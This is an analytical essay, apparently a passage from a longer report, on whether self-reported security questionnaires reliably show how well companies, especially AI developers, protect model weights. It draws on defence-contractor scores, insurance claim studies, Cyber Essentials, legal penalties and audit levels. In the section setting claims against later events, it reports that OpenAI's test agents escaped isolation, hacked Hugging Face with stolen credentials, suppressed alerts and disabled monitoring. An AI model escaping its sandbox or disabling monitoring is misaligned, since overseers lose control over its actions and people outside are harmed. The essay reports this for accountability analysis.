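CMMC self-assessments became a condition of defence contracts on 10 November 2025, and outside certification was due to follow a year later as Phase 2, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). The US Defense Department suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026. Small suppliers had complained of long waits for auditors and costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some were thinking of leaving defence work, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026), a Reuters report. The department gave a task force 60 days to recommend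 reforms. The suspension was still in force on 31 August, when SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) appeared.

The Pentagon paused the audits because of their cost, and nobody argued that self-scores had proved reliable. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* (2026) explains that contractors must still meet the same security requirements, which the department will enforce through self-assessments and selected government inspections.

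That cost would matter much less to a leading AI developer than to a machine shop with 40 employees. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American compliance regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that security gaps were more frequent where verification or another basic element was weak. But they also want requirements to be proportionate to a company's risk and capacity, which CMMC had trouble achieving.

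### Rising scores and falling confidence

Contractors' average self-scores have risen sharply, while their confidence in those scores has dropped. These findings come from an annual survey that Merrill Research conducts for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors.

| Year | Average self-score | "Extremely" or "very" confident that it is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −25 | – |
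| 2023 | −15 | – |
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

The scores for 2025 and 2026 come from Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026), and the earlier ones come from MeriTalk. The 94% figure for 2024 comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*.

The negative averages favor self-assessment in one respect. For three years the typical contractor with a score rated itself very poorly, so respondents will report embarrassing results when the form defines each requirement. x.AI's series of "no" answers in 2024 fits that pattern.

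The jump of 63 points between 2024 and 2026 is harder to interpret. It came as self-assessment became a condition of winning contracts, which gave contractors a reason both to fix their security and to inflate their scores. Confidence may have fallen because contractors examined their systems more closely as audits approached, or because more of them knew their scores were too high. Only 1% felt completely prepared for certification, although CyberSheath has an interest in that finding. Only 67% of respondents had submitted a score, so the averages leave out a third of the sample.

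For readers of AI developers' forms, the defence record is useful mainly as a warning about what can go wrong. A contractor had precise definitions, a legal duty and a contract at stake, and still reported an incorrect score of 104. The institute's respondents had vaguer questions and less to lose, so there is no reason to assume they were more careful. Both groups hold information that foreign states want, but the typical size of their errors could be quite different. The institute's respondents had less to gain from a false yes, since no contract depended on the survey, and a leading developer can afford specialists that a small manufacturer cannot.

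### Which answers went with fewer insurance claims

Companies applying for cyber insurance fill in long security questionnaires, and some later make claims. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) compares the answers with the claims, which provides evidence on whether the answers predict claims.

Marsh McLennan is a broker and consultant, so it arranges insurance and advises the buyers. It matched questionnaire answers with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021, including notices of incidents that led to no insured loss. It turned nearly every answer into a yes or a no, and calculated a "signal strength" for each question:

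$$\text{signal strength} = \frac{P(\text{incident} \mid \text{answered no})}{P(\text{incident} \mid \text{answered yes})}$$

A value of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often as companies with it. Across all industries, 9.6% of organisations had an incident during the year. The last two columns show how often incidents would have followed a yes and a no if that rate holds for the companies that answered each question.

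| Control | Answered yes | Signal strength | Incidents after a yes | Incidents after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 | 8.1% | 45% |
| Software that manages administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 | 4.3% | 12.5% |
| Advanced protection on laptops and other devices | 82% | 2.23 | 7.9% | 17.5% |
| Target of patching "high severity" flaws within a week | 24% | 2.19 | 5.0% | 11% |
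| Fake phishing emails to test staff at least yearly | 89% | 1.76 | 8.9% | 15.6% |

Hardening has by far the highest signal strength, but a yes to that question gave an insurer almost no information, because it lowered the chance of an incident only from 9.6% to 8.1%. A no raised it to 45%. The invented example with 200 companies shows the same asymmetry. Few companies claimed fast patching, and for that question a yes was the more informative answer, cutting the chance of an incident roughly in half.

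The 45% is based on very few companies. Marsh McLennan gives no sample size in the report, although Marsh's *Using cybersecurity analytics to prioritize cybersecurity investments* mentions "hundreds of responses". If there were 500 responses, only 20 companies lacked hardening, and nine of them had incidents. That count could easily have been six or twelve by chance, which would change the signal strength to about 3.7 or 7.4.

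Marsh McLennan writes as though the controls caused the differences, but the study can't establish that because it looked at each control separately, and careful companies have many at once. The patching results suggest that some answers mainly show that a company is careful. Patching "critical" flaws within a week, which ought to matter more than patching "high severity" ones, had a signal strength of only 1.57. Slightly more than half of companies aimed to patch critical flaws that fast, but a company that is equally quick with less urgent flaws is probably diligent about other things too.

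The figures for multifactor login were the oddest. Companies that required it for administrators scored 0.85, and those that required it for their most sensitive data scored 0.84. Taken literally, these figures mean that the companies had more incidents than the others. Marsh McLennan treats the 0.85 as no discernible effect, and reports a better combined figure of 1.44 for companies that had multifactor login for all three of administrators, sensitive data and remote access.

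The company has a commercial interest in the results. It sells security advice, planned to build the results into a model of clients' losses, and benefits if clients believe its questionnaire matters. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the data are proprietary. Respondents also had an incentive to claim controls they lacked, since a company that admitted lacking a key control risked being refused cover. False yeses would tend to make good controls look weaker than they are, because they put companies without the control in the group that supposedly has it.

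Marsh's follow-up, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), drew on thousands of organisations and found more modest differences, though hardening still ranked first. Companies that regularly rehearse their response to a break-in were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Each additional 25% of computers with software that detects and responds to attacks was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach, and phishing-resistant login methods were associated with a 9% lower likelihood than ordinary multifactor login.

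Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that almost every company had some form of multifactor login, so having it no longer set a company apart. Its strength and the number of accounts it covered still mattered. That result should apply to AI developers, whose customers would learn more from the share of accounts with phishing-resistant login than from a "yes" to whether the developer uses multifactor login. The report's percentages should not be applied to AI developers, because they describe ordinary companies and the attacks that lead to insurance claims.

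### Why well-protected firms can report more attacks

Figures such as 0.84 probably arise because companies with a lot to steal take more precautions and also face more attacks, not because multifactor login attracts attackers. A control could lower the risk for every kind of firm and still be more common among breached firms, if the firms that attract attackers are more likely to have it.

| | Firms with the control | Of those, attacked | Firms without it | Of those, attacked |
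|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive targets | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Obscure firms | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

The control helps both groups, but when the groups are combined, the firms that have it suffer more attacks. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the control does harm.

Timing can produce the same pattern, because firms buy protection after an attack. In *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) followed 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020, and matched each with an organisation outside this group of similar size in the same industry. They used a commercial database of installed products, so the results don't depend on what respondents say.

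In 2018, before the attacks, the two groups had security products in about the same number of categories, 1.9 and 2.0 out of 12. By 2022 the attacked organisations had products in 4.3 categories and the others in 3.6. A questionnaire sent out in 2022 would have made the victims look better protected. The 2018 figures are also awkward for anyone who counts ticks, since the number of categories did not distinguish future victims from their peers. (With 102 pairs, the comparison could have missed a modest difference.)

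Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to deal with both problems. They used a compulsory official Israeli survey from 2020 and 2021, which 81% of the 2,500 selected firms answered. Firms reported whether they had each of 20 precautions and whether they had needed to handle an attack in the past 12 months. The analysis covers the 993 firms that knew of the government's security guidance. These firms had 15 of the 20 precautions on average, and 46% had handled an attack.

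A simple regression gave the misleading result. Even after allowing for size, revenue and industry, each additional precaution went with a 2.3-percentage-point *higher* chance of an incident. The researchers therefore looked for something that would have led some firms to take more precautions before the year in question. They chose the guidance itself, which the government had issued in June 2017. The 384 firms that said they had implemented it fully had an average of 15.8 precautions, and 42% of them reported an incident. The other 609 had 14.7 precautions, and 49% reported one. Dividing the difference in incidents by the difference in precautions gives a rough estimate of what one precaution achieves:

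$$\frac{0.42 - 0.49}{15.8 - 14.7} \approx -0.064$$

This technique is called an instrumental variable. After the adjustments for size, industry and so on, each precaution lowers the chance of an incident by an estimated 4.7 percentage points. For large, high-revenue firms that sell online and use cloud services, having all six basic precautions, such as two-factor login and up-to-date software, cuts the estimated chance from 80% to 42%.

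The estimated effect of one precaution is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 1 and a p-value of 0.09. Gandal and colleagues call the evidence robust, and the p-value is below 0.05 in a one-sided test, but many researchers would want a stronger result.

The method also assumes that following the guidance prevents incidents only through the precautions on the list. Gandal and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable and interpret full implementation as a sign of vigilance. But a vigilant firm probably also reads its alerts sooner and removes old accounts faster, and the estimated effect of the listed precautions would include those benefits.

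Self-reporting could also produce the same pattern without any security at all, because a respondent who wants to look good may claim full implementation, tick extra precautions and fail to report an incident. The researchers' partial answer is that only 39% of the firms claimed full implementation, far fewer than if everyone had been trying to impress the government. They would still like to compare the survey with direct observations of controls and attacks.

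They also acknowledge that some firms may have followed the guidance because of an attack. According to their analysis, this would make the precautions look less effective than they are.

Leading AI developers all belong in the top row of the invented table. If one of them reports more attacks than a small rival, exposure alone may explain the difference. The Israeli estimates can't correct for that, because they describe hundreds of mostly ordinary firms. They also don't show which precautions work, because Gandal and colleagues deliberately counted precautions without judging each one.

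### Cyber Essentials

The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, falls between a questionnaire and an audit. It covers five areas: firewalls, secure settings, access to accounts, protection from malicious software, and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation fills in an online self-assessment, a board member signs it off, and an assessor reviews it. Cyber Essentials Plus has the same requirements, but outside testers also check a sample of the organisation's systems. According to the UK government, organisations received 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates in the year to June 2025.

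The official evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), cites a figure from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. A later figure, 92%, comes from the provider of the free insurance that small organisations get with their certificate, according to Anne W's post for the centre, *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024). In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister used the 92% figure to argue that the government could now "prove" that the scheme works.

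The percentage proves less than that, because it is given without the number of claims behind it and could rest on a handful of cases. Certified organisations are also unusual. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* put them at just over 31,000 in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. Most of the certified organisations in Pye Tait Consulting's survey thought they would very likely have put the controls in place anyway, and the evaluators suggest that such organisations may be more inclined towards security to begin with. If so, careful organisations are over-represented among the certified, the reverse of what Edelman found with TRUSTe's privacy seal.

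However, 35% of certified organisations gave government contracts as their main reason for first applying. They needed the certificate to win work, so caution is a weaker explanation for their low claims. Selection would also have to be very strong to account for the whole of an 80% effect. The scheme probably reduces claims, but nobody has established by how much.

The 80% and 92% figures do not separate the two tiers. Comparing claims between the tiers could indicate what outside testing adds to a reviewed questionnaire, but the comparison would need care because organisations that pay for Plus may be richer, more cautious or more exposed.

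Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current or former holders of a Cyber Essentials certificate and 516 organisations that had never held one. Both groups expressed similarly high confidence in their security, and Pye Tait suspects overconfidence. Several certified organisations said applying had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. Among 53 organisations with ISO 27001 but no Cyber Essentials certificate, 42% said they met only some of the five areas' requirements.

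This evidence may apply only partly to AI developers. The free insurance is open only to organisations with a turnover below £20 million and pays at most £25,000, so the later figure comes from small organisations with small claims. The scheme is meant to protect against common, unsophisticated attacks, and Pye Tait Consulting warns that it does not address advanced, targeted ones.

Yet the British officials who designed it started from attacks in which capable attackers had used ordinary techniques against large organisations. They judged that one or more of the five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. Customers should therefore be worried if a developer lacks these basics, whoever the attacker is. Having them closes off the easy routes, but a state agency that wants the weights badly enough will try more difficult ones.

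### Few developers and unnoticed thefts

There are too few leading AI developers to repeat Marsh McLennan's study on them. If a control cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%, a researcher would need about 435 company-years with the control and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Collecting that much data from the nine companies in the institute's 2026 index would take almost a century.

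Theft of model weights is also easy to miss, because a spy who copies the weights leaves the originals in place. When criminals encrypt a company's files, the company notices quickly and may well make an insurance claim. DSIT, the British government department responsible for technology, found in its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack. The true share may be higher, because the figure includes only businesses that noticed one.

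A company with poor monitoring can therefore have a cleaner record than one with good monitoring. Suppose intruders get into Company A in 20% of years and Company B in 10%, but A notices 30% of its intrusions and B notices 90%. A then records an intrusion in 6% of years and B in 9%, although intruders get into A twice as often. The Israeli survey is exposed to this problem because it counted attempts as well as successful attacks, and a firm with nobody watching its network will miss most attempts.

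The known incidents at AI developers also include only those that someone disclosed or discovered. Hacktron's researchers had no wish to stay hidden after breaking into OpenAI employees' accounts, and OpenAI's staff happened to find the recorder behind the television. A competent intelligence service would try to avoid detection. OpenAI's long list of known incidents may reflect weak security or the number of people looking for problems.

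Even a record with no reported breaches would prove little. If nine developers went three years (27 company-years) without a reported theft of model weights, the yearly risk for each company could still be as high as about 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming every theft is reported. If only a quarter of thefts are reported, that limit rises to about 42%.

Another reason insurance records are a poor guide to such thefts is that Marsh McLennan counted incidents without weighting them by cost, so a stolen laptop and a ruinous break-in could each count once. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, put the median yearly loss from a breach at nearly $3 million, while the worst tenth of loss events in 2024 cost more than $28 million on average. A control that prevents many small incidents will score well in a study of claims, even if it does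 nothing against the theft a developer most needs to prevent.

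## Penalties for false answers and checks from outside

Readers can't yet use breach records to determine which AI developers are secure, so a questionnaire becomes more useful only if its answers become more reliable. In the example with 200 companies, 95 of the 100 well-secured ones answered yes, and so did 70 of the 100 poorly secured ones. Suppose 30 of those 70 have the control but are badly defended in other ways, 25 wrongly believe they have it, and 15 are lying.

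A penalty for lying can deter only the 15 companies that lie. If carelessness carries a penalty too, some of the 25 careless companies will check before they answer. An outside inspector can catch both kinds of company, though probably not all of them.

| What changes (invented numbers) | Poorly secured companies that say yes | Chance that a yes comes from a well-secured company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 58% |
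| A penalty deters 10 of the 15 liars | 60 | 61% |
| A penalty for carelessness also leads 15 of the 25 to correct themselves | 45 | 68% |
| An inspector catches four in five false answers | 38 | 71% |
| Nobody gives a false answer | 30 | 76% |

The last row shows the most that penalties and outside checks can achieve. Thirty badly defended companies would still be answering truthfully, so only a better question could separate them from the rest.

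How well a penalty deters liars depends on the chance of discovery as well as the amount. A company that thinks only about money will lie if

$$\text{gain from a yes} > P(\text{discovery}) \times \text{cost of discovery}$$

A $1 million fine with a one-in-twenty chance of discovery costs $50,000 on average. OpenAI offers twice that for a single serious software flaw.

### Answers that bind

A company that gave the Future of Life Institute a false answer in 2024 probably risked only its reputation. The same answer can carry much heavier penalties in a contract, an insurance application or a reply to a regulator.

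| Where the false statement appears | What the company risks |
|---|---|
| Voluntary survey | Embarrassment |
| Claim for payment from the US government (False Claims Act) | Three times the government's loss, plus roughly $14,000 to $29,000 per claim |
| Insurance application | The insurance cover |
| Statement to American consumers (FTC Act) | A binding order, then up to about $53,000 per violation of that order |
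| Statement to the public in California (Unfair Competition Law) | Up to $2,500 per violation, plus court orders |
| Statement about catastrophic risk in California (SB 53) | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Reply to the European Commission (EU AI Act) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The amounts for the two federal laws are those set in 2025.

Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover money from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a contractor that signs without checking its answers may be liable even if nobody there meant to lie. The government must also show that the falsehood mattered to its decision to pay, which is hard if officials knew about the security gap and kept paying.

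The law also makes false answers more likely to be discovered, because whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep between 15% and 30% of what it recovers. The whistleblower who sued MORSECORP over its inflated self-score received $851,000. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that such suits are unconstitutional, and the case went to an appeals court. Without whistleblowers, the government would have to find most false answers itself.

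The False Claims Act can apply to misstatements about security even if no break-in has occurred. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses and misdescribed their security. The Justice Department maintained that the claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the weaknesses. An AI developer could face the same treatment if it misstated its security when selling to the government. In July 2025 the Defense Department also announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and x.AI.

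Insurers have a simpler remedy for a false answer: they can seek to cancel the policy. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, told the insurer Travelers that it required multifactor login for remote access and for administrators, and its chief executive signed the statement. After criminals attacked the company with ransomware in May 2022, Travelers investigated and concluded that multifactor login protected only the firewall. It sued in July to cancel the policy. In August the two sides agreed to treat the policy as void from the start, so no court decided whether the answer was false.

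Illinois law lets an insurer cancel a policy over a misstatement that materially affected the risk, even if the customer did not intend to deceive, so carelessness carries a penalty here too. But Travelers checked the answer only after an attack, and in Marsh McLennan's data only about one organisation in ten had an incident in a year. If a spy copied a developer's weights unnoticed, the developer would never make a claim, and its insurer would have no reason to check its answers.

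### Promises to the public

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that mislead the public about security. In 2020 it alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for its video meetings while keeping keys that would have let it access their content. Zoom settled without paying a fine, but it had to run a security programme and, as the main penalty, let outsiders assess it every two years.

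In mid-October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI, as the agency confirmed to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands run to more than 50 pages each, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, which cites Axios. They cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. With these, officials can compare what a company told customers with what its staff wrote to each other, which readers of a public survey cannot do. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the agency also plans to send demands to third parties. A demand for documents is not an accusation, and the FTC may find nothing to act on.

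On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes it as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. Part of his case is that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he considers risky.

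Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that Bonta seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on how a court counts violations. Counting one for each of the 80 incidents Bonta cites would bring it to $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, while counting one for each of a million misled users would bring it to $2.5 billion. The demand that OpenAI install monitoring and secure its test environments could matter more than either figure.

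### Laws that require an answer

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is closer to a security questionnaire. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by outsiders and insiders. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

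A false statement doesn't violate the law if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception protects a respondent who asked the right colleagues and got a wrong answer, but it may not protect one who asked nobody. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. A false "yes" to a question about cameras in a sales office would probably fall outside the law, because it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

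SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer could lose its best model to a spy and have no duty under that definition to tell California.

Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission choose which documents and information to demand from the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. A lawyer may answer on the company's behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for the contents. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine providers for negligent as well as intentional violations. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

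The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, so the Commission has good grounds to ask who can copy the weights. Its power to fine these providers began only on 2 August 2026, and there is little enforcement to judge it by.

The United States nearly had its own compulsory questionnaire. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies planning very large training runs notify it every quarter and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. The subjects included who held the model weights and what physical and digital measures protected them, almost exactly what was missing from the institute's 2024 form. The proposal was based on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, and the department never put the rule into effect. Reuters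 reported that members of Congress have since proposed a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

### What an auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. RAND's security levels describe how strong an attacker a company can withstand. The two scales are easy to confuse, but an audit at a very high assurance level could conclude that a company's security is terrible.

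| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What can still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Test access to models, some internal documents, written statements by the company, a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Sampled logs, records of decisions and past incidents, security documents, interviews across departments | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
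| AAL-3 | Years | Any system or process, relevant internal messages, continuous monitoring | Collusion, tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and short-notice inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was not yet feasible. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

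At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. The audit is better than a questionnaire on what the auditor tests, such as a model's dangerous abilities, but not much better on a claim like "we log all access to our weights". AAL-2 is the first level at which Brundage and colleagues expect an audit to detect failures of basic security controls.

Even then, sampling leaves gaps. Suppose a developer keeps copies of its weights on 40 systems, two of which have no access logs, and the auditor examines 10 systems at random. The chance of missing both bad ones is

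$$\frac{30}{40} \times \frac{29}{39} \approx 0.56$$

An honest auditor would report no problem more often than not. If the company chose the sample, the chance of finding a problem could be lower. For this question, an auditor would do better to check every system that holds weights, which is feasible only if the company knows where its copies are.

Brundage and colleagues include theft of models and user data among the four kinds of risk an audit should cover. They would let a specialist firm do the security testing, but want the lead auditor to see the results so that there are no gaps between the coverage of ordinary network security and of threats specific to AI. They also want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, much as financial auditors do. An unexplained blank answer would then count against a company, at least if it had agreed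 to an audit.

The paper advises against letting companies pick and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that made the allegations against Delve so damaging. Nobody has yet found a replacement for that arrangement. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers and would benefit from more audits, although one of them, METR, takes no payment for its assessments.

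### The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have given outsiders access since the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes how evaluators are to see safety information that the company considers too sensitive to publish, and report their conclusions.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity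 nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

METR had such access in an earlier project at Anthropic, where it spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in question posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

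Readers can't examine most of the grounds for METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The public must therefore trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR had no stake in the answer and could say when the redactions mattered. The assessment covered research speed, so it isn't evidence of whether Anthropic's *security* statements are too optimistic.

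OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | One of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months | Only pre-approved staff may discuss substance freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Not announced | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
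| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks | No published results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not announced | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its access is not comparable to that. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships,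 and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors investigate. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

One of Apollo's terms would improve any questionnaire. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it confirms the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. But if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. This makes a refusal visible and ties it to a specific question, unlike a blank box on the institute's form.

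None of the four published remits at OpenAI covers information security. The assessors are studying how models behave and whether the safeguards around them work, and none has the stated task of checking who can copy the weights, whether contractors use security keys, or how visitors get into the building. The blogger thezvi complains more broadly that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. At Anthropic, METR's freedom to report on incidents and practices could extend to security, but its two November publications concern research speed. A developer's truthful announcement in late 2026 that independent experts work inside its offices is therefore little reason to give more credit to its answers about security staff and weight storage.

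### Claims set beside later events

Incidents offer a cruder check than audits, and a claim has to be specific before an incident can contradict it.

In 2025, for example, OpenAI told the OECD that it logs and monitors its restricted test environments. On 21 July 2026 it announced that its agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI had assured the public of testing "under strict controls and with constant oversight". That phrase is a reporter's paraphrase of the lawsuit, and a court would want OpenAI's exact words.

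The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, the attack lasted more than two days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem every major lab has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's technical report, a separate independent report, and stronger safeguards.

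The attack refutes any claim that the test environment was reliably isolated, but it doesn't show that OpenAI kept no logs. Plenty of records existed, since Mother Jones reported that the outside researchers who investigated had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Those records don't establish that anyone was watching at the time. Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of the escape, and OpenAI itself reported in October that agents had managed to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The answer "We log and monitor" can therefore be accurate about logging but much less so about monitoring. The attack also doesn't show that a person could steal the weights, because the environment failed to keep software in, and keeping thieves out takes different controls.

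In August 2025, x.AI published a claim that it could stop "a motivated non-state actor". Later that month, it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied trade secrets in July before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The lawsuit does not prove that he did, and the trade secrets may not be the critical information about x.AI's models that the claim covers. But if the allegation is true, an employee with a motive took valuable material a few weeks before x.AI published the claim.

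x.AI says it found the copying in its security logs. That supports the narrower claim that the company can detect copying by an insider after it happens. This put x.AI in an awkward position, because a company suing over trade secrets has to convince the court that it took reasonable measures to protect them.

In July 2023 OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights. Earlier that year, a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

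Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said he had warned the board in a memo that security was "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign states. OpenAI said that his concerns had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with his description of its security. He wrote the memo while he still worked there, before he had a dismissed employee's reasons to be harsh. Reuters reported in 2026 that other employees had raised concerns about operational security for years.

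None of this refutes the promise, which didn't specify an amount or an attacker. The forum break-in is also weak evidence about the security of the weights, since the hacker reached conversations but not the systems that hold models.

A narrow claim can also remain credible after an embarrassing incident. In 2026, people got into Anthropic's Mythos model through a contractor and used it on Anthropic's systems, which is different from copying its weights. The episode is evidence about contractors and access controls, but Anthropic's 2025 claim about protecting its weights from theft is about as credible as before.

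### What access and liability cost

Each auditor is another person who could leak information. Brundage and colleagues warn that deep access could expose intellectual property or security-sensitive material to leaks, theft or sabotage, and that auditors who work for several developers may carry information between them. METR, for example, now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies can reduce the risk by issuing monitored devices and keeping the work on site. They can also let auditors read material without letting them copy it. An auditor who wants to know how many people can download the weights needs to see the list of permissions but doesn't need permission to download the weights.

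OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix findings before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for security, but a long delay would let a company sell its product for months based on an answer it already knew was wrong.

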